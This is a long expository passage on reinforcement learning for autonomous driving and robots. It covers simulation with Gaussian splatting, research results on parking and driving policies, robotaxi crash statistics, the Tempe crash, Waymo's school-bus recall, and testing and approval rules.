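Randomised physics is little help to a policy that steers by camera if the simulated images look nothing like real ones. Gaussian splatting deals with this by rebuilding a real place from recorded images. It represents the place as a large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids and adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and opacities until the rendered views match the recordings. The colour of a pixel is

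$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j),$$

where $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the $i$-th ellipsoid along the line of sight, counting from the camera. If the nearest ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.6 and the next has 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the colour. Since the scene is three-dimensional, the simulator can also render views from places where the recording car never went, although the images get worse as the simulated car strays from the recorded path.

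In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based driving policy in simulation because they considered reinforcement learning on real roads too dangerous and too expensive. The policy first learned to imitate human drivers from 2,000 hours of recordings. The researchers then chose 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and rebuilt each one as a simulated scene. The policy practised in 3,968 of these scenes, with penalties for collisions and for straying too far from the human driver's path. The researchers ran one round of imitation for every four rounds of reinforcement learning to keep the policy's driving similar to a person's. They tested it in the other 337 scenes.

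The finished policy collided in about 30 of the 337 test scenes (a collision ratio of 0.089), while the best of three earlier imitation methods collided in about 91 (0.270). A fairer measure of what reinforcement learning added is the same policy with further training by imitation alone, which collided in about 77 scenes, a difference far too large to be chance. The four-to-one ratio of training rounds matters less than it seems to. With eight rounds to one, the policy collided in about 42 scenes, and chance could explain the difference between 30 and 42. Gao and colleagues also appear to have compared the ratios on the same scenes they used for the final test.

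The other vehicles in these scenes repeat their recorded movements and ignore the policy's car. If one is about to hit it from behind, RAD's training encourages the policy to accelerate. A real driver behind would usually brake, so the policy may learn to speed up when it should not. A crash or a large deviation also ends the episode, because the images become unreliable from then on, so the policy gets little practice at recovering from its own larger errors. After training, the policy still crashed in one of every 11 test scenes. The researchers had picked those scenes for their danger, but a policy with that record isn't ready to drive without supervision.

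### Parking real cars

Parking provides better evidence about transfer, because researchers have run the policies on real cars. In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a handheld device to scan four car parks and one mechanical parking bay, then rebuilt them in simulation with Gaussian splatting. They trained a policy in these reconstructions to park from camera images, varying the image exposure, the camera settings and the exact position of the target space. They then ran it on a real car without further training, apparently in the same five places. In 100 attempts, the car parked 71 times and collided 17 times. In the mechanical bay, which left about 10 cm on each side, it succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts and collided in five.

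The simulated results were fairly close to the real ones. In ordinary spaces, the policy succeeded in 83.5% of simulated attempts and 75% of real ones, and collided in 11.5% of simulated attempts and 15% of real ones. Crashes during training did no damage because they happened in simulation, but when the trained policy drove a real car, it still collided in about one of every six attempts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally guarantee safety and recommend adding a safety filter or a fallback planner.

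They also trained policies with three kinds of simulated images and tested each policy on the real car in ordinary spaces.

| Images used in training | Success in simulation | Success on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's hand-made scenes | 79.5% | 0 of 20 |
| Scanned scenes, rebuilt as solid surfaces | 76.0% | 9 of 20 |
| Scanned scenes, rebuilt with Gaussian splatting | 82.5% | 14 of 20 |

The vehicle model and the training procedure were as similar as possible, so the images explain most of the difference. The policy trained on CARLA's images did about as well in simulation as the others but never parked the real car. A high score in a simulator is therefore poor evidence of real performance unless someone has checked the simulator against reality. Gaussian splatting's lead over solid surfaces could be due to chance, since each had only 20 attempts.

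A simulator can also undo a crash. In *ParkingWorld*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from REAP's policy and had a person watch it train. After a failure, the simulator returned the car to an earlier saved position, and the person drove it from there to the parking space. The person could therefore wait for a failure before stepping in, whereas a safety driver on a road has to act before the crash. The learner stored the failed attempt with the successful correction and trained on both.

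In 200 simulated attempts, the new policy succeeded in 88% and collided in 4%. Under the same conditions, REAP's policy succeeded in 68.5% and collided in 22%. On a real car, the new policy parked in 16 of 20 attempts and REAP's policy in 11. The driver recorded one near-collision with the new policy and three with REAP's. The improvement in simulation is clear, but the differences on the real car could be due to chance.

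### Where companies run their reinforcement learning

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, the driving policy uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, so the trial and error happens there rather than on the road, and a separate model called the Critic evaluates its driving. In the outer loop, the Critic searches records of real driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, tests the retrained policy in the simulator, and updates the cars only after a safety review.

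In Waymo's simulator, the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient because the other vehicles in them don't respond to the car, a weakness that RAD's scenes share. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a newer simulator that generates camera and lidar images of events such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. But the company insists that no amount of simulation can replace driverless miles, since real roads produce situations that simulations might "unconsciously smooth over".

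PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, also trains by self-play in simulation. Before a real truck carries out what the learned policy proposes, a separate layer called Guardrails checks several possible paths for collisions and other basic limits. Waymo also trains in simulation, and its cars have an independent layer for the same purpose.

The evidence on Tesla is more indirect. The trade publication Teslarati reports that the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a neural world simulator and a form of Gaussian splatting that rebuilds scenes in milliseconds. A forum post, *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, quotes Tesla as saying its simulator allows "a very powerful reinforcement learning loop". All these accounts come from the companies themselves and serve partly as publicity, but they consistently describe the exploration as taking place in simulation.

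The simulators' realism is harder to establish. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another developer, gave its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on how similarly the vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. Waymo says its internal benchmarks show that its simulator is the most realistic so far. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. The REAP experiments support her position, since the policy with a simulated success rate of 79.5% failed every real attempt. However, a single realism score could still hide large errors in rare situations, where simulation is most useful and real data for checking it are scarcest.

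### Constraints where nothing can break

It is not obvious why anyone should prevent constraint violations in simulation if they are harmless there. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prevented them with a method called robust safe gradient flow, then transferred the policies directly to real robots.

Let $V_1(\theta)$ measure how far a policy with network parameters $\theta$ exceeds its limit, so that zero or less means that it complies. At each update, the method looks for the change $\xi$ that is closest to the one that would improve the task reward fastest, subject to

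$$\alpha V_1(\theta) + \nabla V_1(\theta)^\top \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0.$$

This resembles the barrier condition in a safety filter, but it applies to the network's parameters instead of the machine's position. If $\alpha = 1$ and the last term is ignored, an update may raise $V_1$ at a rate of at most 0.2 when $V_1$ is −0.2. When $V_1$ is zero, it must not rise, and when it is above zero, it must fall. The last term discourages long steps because the gradient $\nabla V_1$ is reliable only for policies near the current one.

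The limit applies to an average, but if it is strict enough, it also bounds the share of episodes that contain an unsafe step. If a policy averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, at most 5% of its episodes can contain one. The 5% figure assumes undiscounted costs. Mestres and colleagues found that discounting worked better in practice, but it weakens the guarantee. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, their formula raises the bound from 5% to about 150%, which no longer limits how many episodes can be unsafe.

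They also prove that if the first policy complies and the algorithm tries each policy in enough episodes, all later policies are likely to stay close to the limit. For a hypothetical network with 100,000 parameters and gradient estimates between −1 and 1, the theorem would require about 490 million episodes per update to achieve a tolerance of 0.1 with 99% confidence over 1,000 updates. Mestres and colleagues confirm that their experiments did not meet the theorem's requirement. They also lacked a tight bound on the errors in their estimates, on which the guarantee depends.

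In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot was trained to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone was trained to fly between changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The humanoid had limits on its height and, for walking, also on its tilt and balance. To prepare the robots for the real world, the simulation included random disturbances, friction and sensor errors for the humanoid, and variations in thrust, drag and delay for the drone. Averaged over five runs, the new method broke the humanoid's limits much less often than PPO with the same reward. On the squatting task, it was also safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

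The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These demonstrations show that the policies can work on hardware, but not how often they fail.

On the squatting task, ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as the new method and performed about as well. The constraint mainly saved the researchers from searching for the right penalty weight. In a simulator, trying a bad weight only wastes computing time, but the search was a bigger problem on the drone task because larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

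Enforcing constraints in simulation could be more useful if the robot keeps learning after deployment. Methods such as SOOPER need a starting policy that already respects the limits, and a policy trained in simulation under the same limits is a natural candidate. But preventing violations in simulation also has a drawback. Gigaflow's policy learned to cope with reckless drivers because some of the simulated drivers were reckless, and blocking every violation would have removed that experience from its training.

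### What simulators get wrong

A learner cannot distinguish a useful trick from a fault in the simulator. Sisask and colleagues represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars that crossed it. Some cars learned to drive around the end of the line, in the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA, another simulator, and attributed about 16% to this trick. They attributed most of the others to the two simulators' different rules for when a car has run a red light.

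Sisask and colleagues note that Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although as far as they can tell its simulator treated them in much the same way. This makes it hard to predict which simulator faults a policy will learn to exploit. Engineers can correct a fault and retrain the policy only once they have noticed the fault. This one showed up when the policy moved to a second simulator. A fault that both simulators shared might not show up until the policy was on the road.

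Small physical details can also decide whether a policy works. REAP's mechanical bay slopes and is shorter than the car, so the rear of the car has to hang over a low barrier. On a flat map, that barrier would look like a wall and parking would be impossible. Li and colleagues therefore added heights to their simulator, which they could do because they knew the bay. They attribute most of the real car's remaining loss of performance to errors in its control system, which the simulator did not fully model. The air hockey arm had also lost most of its accuracy because of small errors in simulated motion.

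Human drivers are harder to simulate than fixed objects such as parking bays. In self-play, every driver shares the same policy, so they can develop their own customs. For example, when two cars meet in a narrow street, the longer one might always go first. This custom can fail when one of the drivers is a person who doesn't know it. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and addresses it by adding a reward signal from a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses a small amount of human data, as its title indicates. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the visual gap between simulation and reality by training policies on simulated images and then adapting their perception to real ones.

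Recordings of human traffic cannot fully show how people will react to driverless cars, because they mostly show how people respond to other people. Waymo says that test drivers and simulations cannot reproduce the full range of reactions its cars encounter when nobody is behind the wheel. If that is right, some of the information a simulator needs can be collected only after a policy is on the road.

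### Learning again after delivery

A machine that has to adapt after delivery may still need to learn in the real world. A robotaxi company can avoid this by keeping the policy on the road fixed and retraining it centrally. That is harder for a household robot whose gripper has worn down, or that arrives in a kitchen nobody has scanned. The robot needs either a simulation of its own surroundings or permission to experiment in them. Simulation is becoming practical for places that do not change much, since Li and colleagues needed only about an hour to build a simulated car park. If the robot experiments in its real surroundings, every violation again has real consequences, and it needs the same safety filters, fallback policies and human supervision as any other machine that learns on hardware.

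In 2019, Ray and colleagues predicted, without saying when, that the difficulty of building useful simulators would cause a shift towards training directly in the real world, especially where people interact with the AI or the system is very complex.

Reinforcement learning for driving has mostly not been done on real roads, although traffic is full of human interaction, which is difficult to simulate. Developers instead built simulators in which other road users react, and added human data. H-DSAC is an exception because it was trained on campus roads, though its route was simple.

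The prediction has held up better for robot arms, which researchers now often fine-tune on hardware, usually after training on demonstrations. But the reason is probably that contact is hard to simulate, since these robots mostly handle plugs, cables and cloth. Ray and colleagues' main example was interaction with people. In driving, the source of the data has shifted towards the real world. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, and its driverless cars now supply far more data than those recordings, but the company still describes its reinforcement learning as taking place in the simulator.

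## Safety records of automated vehicles on public roads

Even if companies explore in a simulator, the resulting policies still make mistakes on public roads. Robotaxi fleets have now driven far enough for their crash records to be informative. These records measure how often cars crash while running software that engineers considered ready, not how often an agent errs while it learns.

Each Waymo car runs one software release until the company replaces it. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo traces a fault to its release of 20 August 2025. It corrected the fault with another release, which reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, outside its "normal software release cadence". Waymo says that it checks every new release against acceptance criteria before deploying it. The filing does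 not describe a car that changes its own policy while driving, but Waymo retrains the policy partly on records of real trips, so development continues on public roads.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of people driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash in which another road user or object touched the car, regardless of fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts and do not account for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

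| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so the remaining doubt is whether the comparison is fair. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Robotaxis also carry fewer people who could be hurt, because they have no driver and are sometimes empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

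The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, drowsy and distracted ones, and many drive older cars. The figures therefore show that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver, but not that they crash less than a sober and attentive one. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing its cars with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. The crash comparison also leaves out freeways, does not adjust for the time of day, and comes from cities with hardly any snow.

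An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) analyses crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, including only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. Counting error alone gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75%, and the researchers' judgements about which crashes to include add more uncertainty. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

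Waymo's researchers have also published their method and earlier results in a peer-reviewed journal. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the study covered 56 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo later reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes over about 170 million miles. That total includes the earlier miles, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

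### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record is much harder to interpret because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars and had reported 14 crashes after about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, Grzelewski (2026) cites an estimate that the fleet had driven 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles, and calls this nearly four times the rate for human drivers.

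How much more often Tesla's robotaxis crash than human drivers depends on the comparison group. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) uses two. The robotaxis' crash rate is four times that of average Tesla drivers (with an interval of about 2.2 to 6.7 times), based on Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for those drivers. It is almost nine times the national rate, based on a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles.

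The second comparison probably uses the national rate of crashes per mile when it should use crashed vehicles per mile, an error that Waymo warns about. When two cars collide, national statistics count one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi company reports every crash involving any of its cars. By Waymo's figures for 2022, Americans had one police-reported crash every 540,000 miles but one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles. Using the crashed-vehicle rate reduces "nine times" to about five times.

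Many of the reported crashes may also be too minor to appear in police statistics. IIHS judged 22% of the automated-vehicle crashes it reviewed to be serious enough to appear there. If the same were true of Tesla's 14, about three would remain, or one every 270,000 miles, which is close to the human rate. With so few crashes, the uncertainty interval would run from a quarter of the human rate to more than three times that rate. Tesla's share of serious enough crashes is probably above 22%, since the reporting rules have excluded more minor incidents since 2025. Tesla could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing details of the crashes, but TechSpot reports that it heavily redacts its crash reports.

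There is even less evidence for cars without a supervisor. In July 2026, Tesla said that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla probably does not count every collision as "notable". EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) lists two collisions involving unsupervised Teslas between mid-June and mid-July, both while the Tesla was stationary.

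Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that only four happened in driverless service, all at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver aboard.

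In early December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this total includes supervised driving. Without separate figures for supervised and driverless miles, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for its driverless cars. A crash rate from supervised miles would not be a substitute, because it measures the driving policy and the safety monitor together.

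### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software identified an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Uber had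 also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

At 44 mph, a car that can brake at 6 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop. The Volvo was about 110 metres away when it first detected Herzberg, so it could have started braking almost four seconds later and still stopped in time. Braking at that rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to about 22 mph.

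The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers too little, and not doing enough about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

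In the formula Peng and colleagues derived for supervised training, $\kappa$ is the probability that the learner does something undesired and the person fails to stop it. The Tempe crash suggests that $\kappa$ depends heavily on the employer, who can lower it by putting a second person in the car or installing a camera that detects a distracted driver.

### Why takeover counts are poor evidence

Developers and journalists have often used the number of miles between takeovers to compare test fleets. Suppose that in every 100,000 miles a car makes $h$ errors that would cause a crash, the driver catches a share $q$ of them, and the driver also takes over $u$ times when there was no need. The numbers of takeovers and crashes are then

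$$T = hq + u, \qquad C = h(1-q).$$

In an invented example, one fleet makes 2 dangerous errors, and its drivers catch 99% of them but also take over 18 times unnecessarily. A second fleet makes 4 dangerous errors, and its less attentive drivers catch 90% of them and take over unnecessarily only once. The second fleet has 20 times as many crashes, yet it looks more than four times as good when judged by takeovers, because it records 4.6 and the first records about 20.

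A company can also lower its count by choosing easier roads, defining a takeover narrowly or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer makes testing more dangerous. A count also doesn't show when the driver took over. In Tempe, the driver disengaged the automated system by taking hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and a simple log would list this as an ordinary takeover.

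Engineers can still replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it. But once a fleet has no drivers aboard, there are no more takeovers of this kind.

### How many miles rule out a given risk

Crashes are better evidence than takeovers, but the worst ones are rare. If events happen independently at a rate $r$ per mile, the probability of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

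$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By NHTSA's early estimates for 2025, the United States has about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with no fatal events that a fleet does better than that, its operator needs

$$n = \frac{3}{1.1 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 273 \text{ million miles}.$$

Waymo had driven almost exactly this distance by June 2026. Even with no deaths over those miles, it would fall just short of demonstrating a lower fatality rate than the national one. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it counts people killed rather than fatal crashes and covers freeways and rural roads as well as city streets. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference.

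A realistic fleet would have some fatal events. At half the national rate, it would typically need to drive about 1.1 billion miles, with six such events, before the upper bound on its rate fell below 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, 1.1 billion miles would take just over five years.

If "zero notable incidents" means that nobody was injured, the same rule gives an upper bound of 7.9 injury crashes per million miles for Tesla's 380,000 miles. That is more than twice the human rate of 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin. A fleet with that human rate would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

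### What a software update does to old miles

These calculations assume a constant rate, as if one policy had driven every mile, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many releases. In the opening document for its first school-bus inquiry, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. The release of 20 August reached most of the fleet in mid-September and was replaced in November, so it drove for about eight weeks, or 16 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the upper bound would be 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the national rate, so a company replaces a release long before it has enough miles to judge how often that release kills people.

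A bad release can also go unnoticed in the overall crash rate. If one release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 16 million miles, it would add about 11 crashes to Waymo's 183. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

Waymo argues that it should combine data from different releases because splitting the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each. It also notes that researchers have long combined data from several manufacturers to measure the average effect of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. This reasoning works well for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but less well for deciding whether to allow the next release on the road. For that decision, Waymo relies on separate tests of each candidate.

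Old miles still carry some information, because most of the software usually stays the same. An analyst could count them at a discount:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = n_{\text{new}} + w\,n_{\text{old}}$$

With 16 million new miles and 255 million old ones given a weight $w$ of 0.1, the effective total is 41.5 million. But engineers cannot estimate $w$ from crash records until the new release has driven a long way. Until then, they have to judge it from what they changed and how the new version performs in tests, and a small change can have unexpected effects.

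### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's August software release introduced a fault in how its cars responded to school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to the recall filing published by NHTSA, some cars that had stopped correctly then calculated that they were in the bus's way, and drove on while children could still be crossing. More than 100 million miles of driving with earlier releases had not revealed the fault, because those releases did not have it.

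Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September 2025 and finished installing a correction on 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, so the events did not add to the crash rates in its safety data. In terms of a constrained Markov decision process, the cars violated a constraint that the published statistics do not measure.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin school district told Waymo that it had counted 19 times when the company's vehicles illegally passed school buses between the start of the school year and 20 November. Waymo announced a formal recall in December but declined to suspend service in school districts because it believed its software fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's count had reached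 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

One of the later cases had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked an assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this account but does not yet name a probable cause. The car requested help when uncertain, as its designers intended, and retraining its driving policy would not by itself correct a mistake by the assistant.

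On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, as quoted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company will answer the regulator's questions and welcomes discussion of how recalls should work for software that can change over time. Citations are an incomplete measure, since a car can pass a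 bus illegally without being ticketed.

Most incidents came after the correction, but they did not necessarily become more frequent, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release drove for about nine school weeks before Waymo had replaced it everywhere, and roughly 35 more school weeks passed before the query opened. If the correction had made no difference, about four fifths of the incidents would have come afterwards, and more than that as the fleet grew. If the true share was 60%, for example, the weekly rate fell by about 60%. The later incidents show that the correction did not end the behaviour. Outsiders cannot calculate how much it helped because, as Bot Mutiny points out, NHTSA treats the total as confidential.

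Neither the Tempe crash nor the school-bus incidents are evidence for or against reinforcement learning. The NTSB attributed the crash to a distracted driver and the company's weak safety culture, and the software faults it described were in how the car tracked objects and delayed its braking. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in its simulator, but it did not explain in its recall filing how it produced the new prediction method. None of the cars was exploring at the time. To find out whether reinforcement learning makes driving software more error-prone, researchers would need to compare two fleets that drive the same streets and differ mainly in how their policies were trained, and none of these records contains such a comparison.

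## What laws and technical standards require of systems that are still learning

The published scopes and summaries of the main vehicle and robot rules set no limit on constraint violations during training, though such a limit would be an obvious rule for a machine that is still learning. The rules govern permission to operate, the company's evidence that its product is safe, the reporting of serious crashes, and the force with which a robot may touch a person. Crash records can't inform some decisions, because a regulator has to decide whether a company may test on public roads, and a factory owner whether people may work beside a robot, before any such records exist.

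### Testing permits in California

Under California DMV rules dated 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy ones (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The manufacturer must also provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Some of the rules took effect immediately and others over the following months, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The new rules don't change the state Public Utilities Commission's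 separate requirements for robotaxi companies (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. Even if a light vehicle had no injury crashes in 50,000 miles, its true rate could be as high as 60 per million miles at the 95% confidence level, about 18 times the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin. After 500,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound would be 6 per million, still almost twice that human rate. The requirement ensures a minimum of experience, and the manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle is safe in its safety case.

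California's nearest equivalent to a count of constraint violations is the "notice of noncompliance" for driverless cars. Police have been able to issue one since 1 July 2026 when such a car breaks a traffic law, according to Particle News' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*. The company must report each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in serious cases. The DMV can respond to repeated or serious violations by restricting the fleet's size or routes, or by suspending or revoking the permit. This works a little like a cost budget, but the budget has no published number, and only violations that an officer notices count toward it.

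To repeat the Tianjin experiment on a street in California, a company would need a testing permit and a safety driver. Neither requirement would cap the number of takeovers or near misses during training.

### Federal crash reports

The United States has no federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems. NHTSA relies largely on recalls and on its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA amended the order for the third time in 2025. It covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. A crash counts if the system was in use at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. In 2026, NHTSA asked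 for approval to keep collecting these reports for another three years.

The 30-second window covers crashes in which a human takes over just before impact. A rule based only on who was in control at the moment of the crash could have classified Uber's car in Tempe as under human control, because the safety driver took the wheel just before it hit.

But the order records outcomes, so it reveals little about a learning system whose supervisor intervenes in time. If a policy steers towards a cyclist ten times and the driver brakes in time each time, the company has no crash to report. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, recommends that authorities also require reports when automated systems disengage during testing, and suggests that near misses may be relevant too. It says these reports should include the conditions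 and the distance driven, which would supply the mileage figures missing from Tesla's record.

Counting near misses requires a definition of what qualifies as one. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The researchers tested two warning measures on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would pick out the crash about 88% of the time, and the time to collision about 83% of the time. Crashes are so rare that most alarms from either measure would still come from normal driving. Even so, a rise in alarms after a software update could warn engineers long before crash counts did.

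### The United Nations regulation

In most of the world outside the United States, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The United Nations has written common rules for approving automated driving systems that drive by themselves in at least some conditions. The rules have two versions with the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each of those countries should start a process to incorporate all or part of the template, or give notice of why it cannot.

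UN News (2026) reported the adoption of Regulation No. 185 in June, but the regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that it would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. Unless it draws that many objections, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022).

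A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the evidence as a safety case and a safety management system, which is the manufacturer's process for finding and controlling risks. Testing should include simulation, tracks and real roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on these obligations than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

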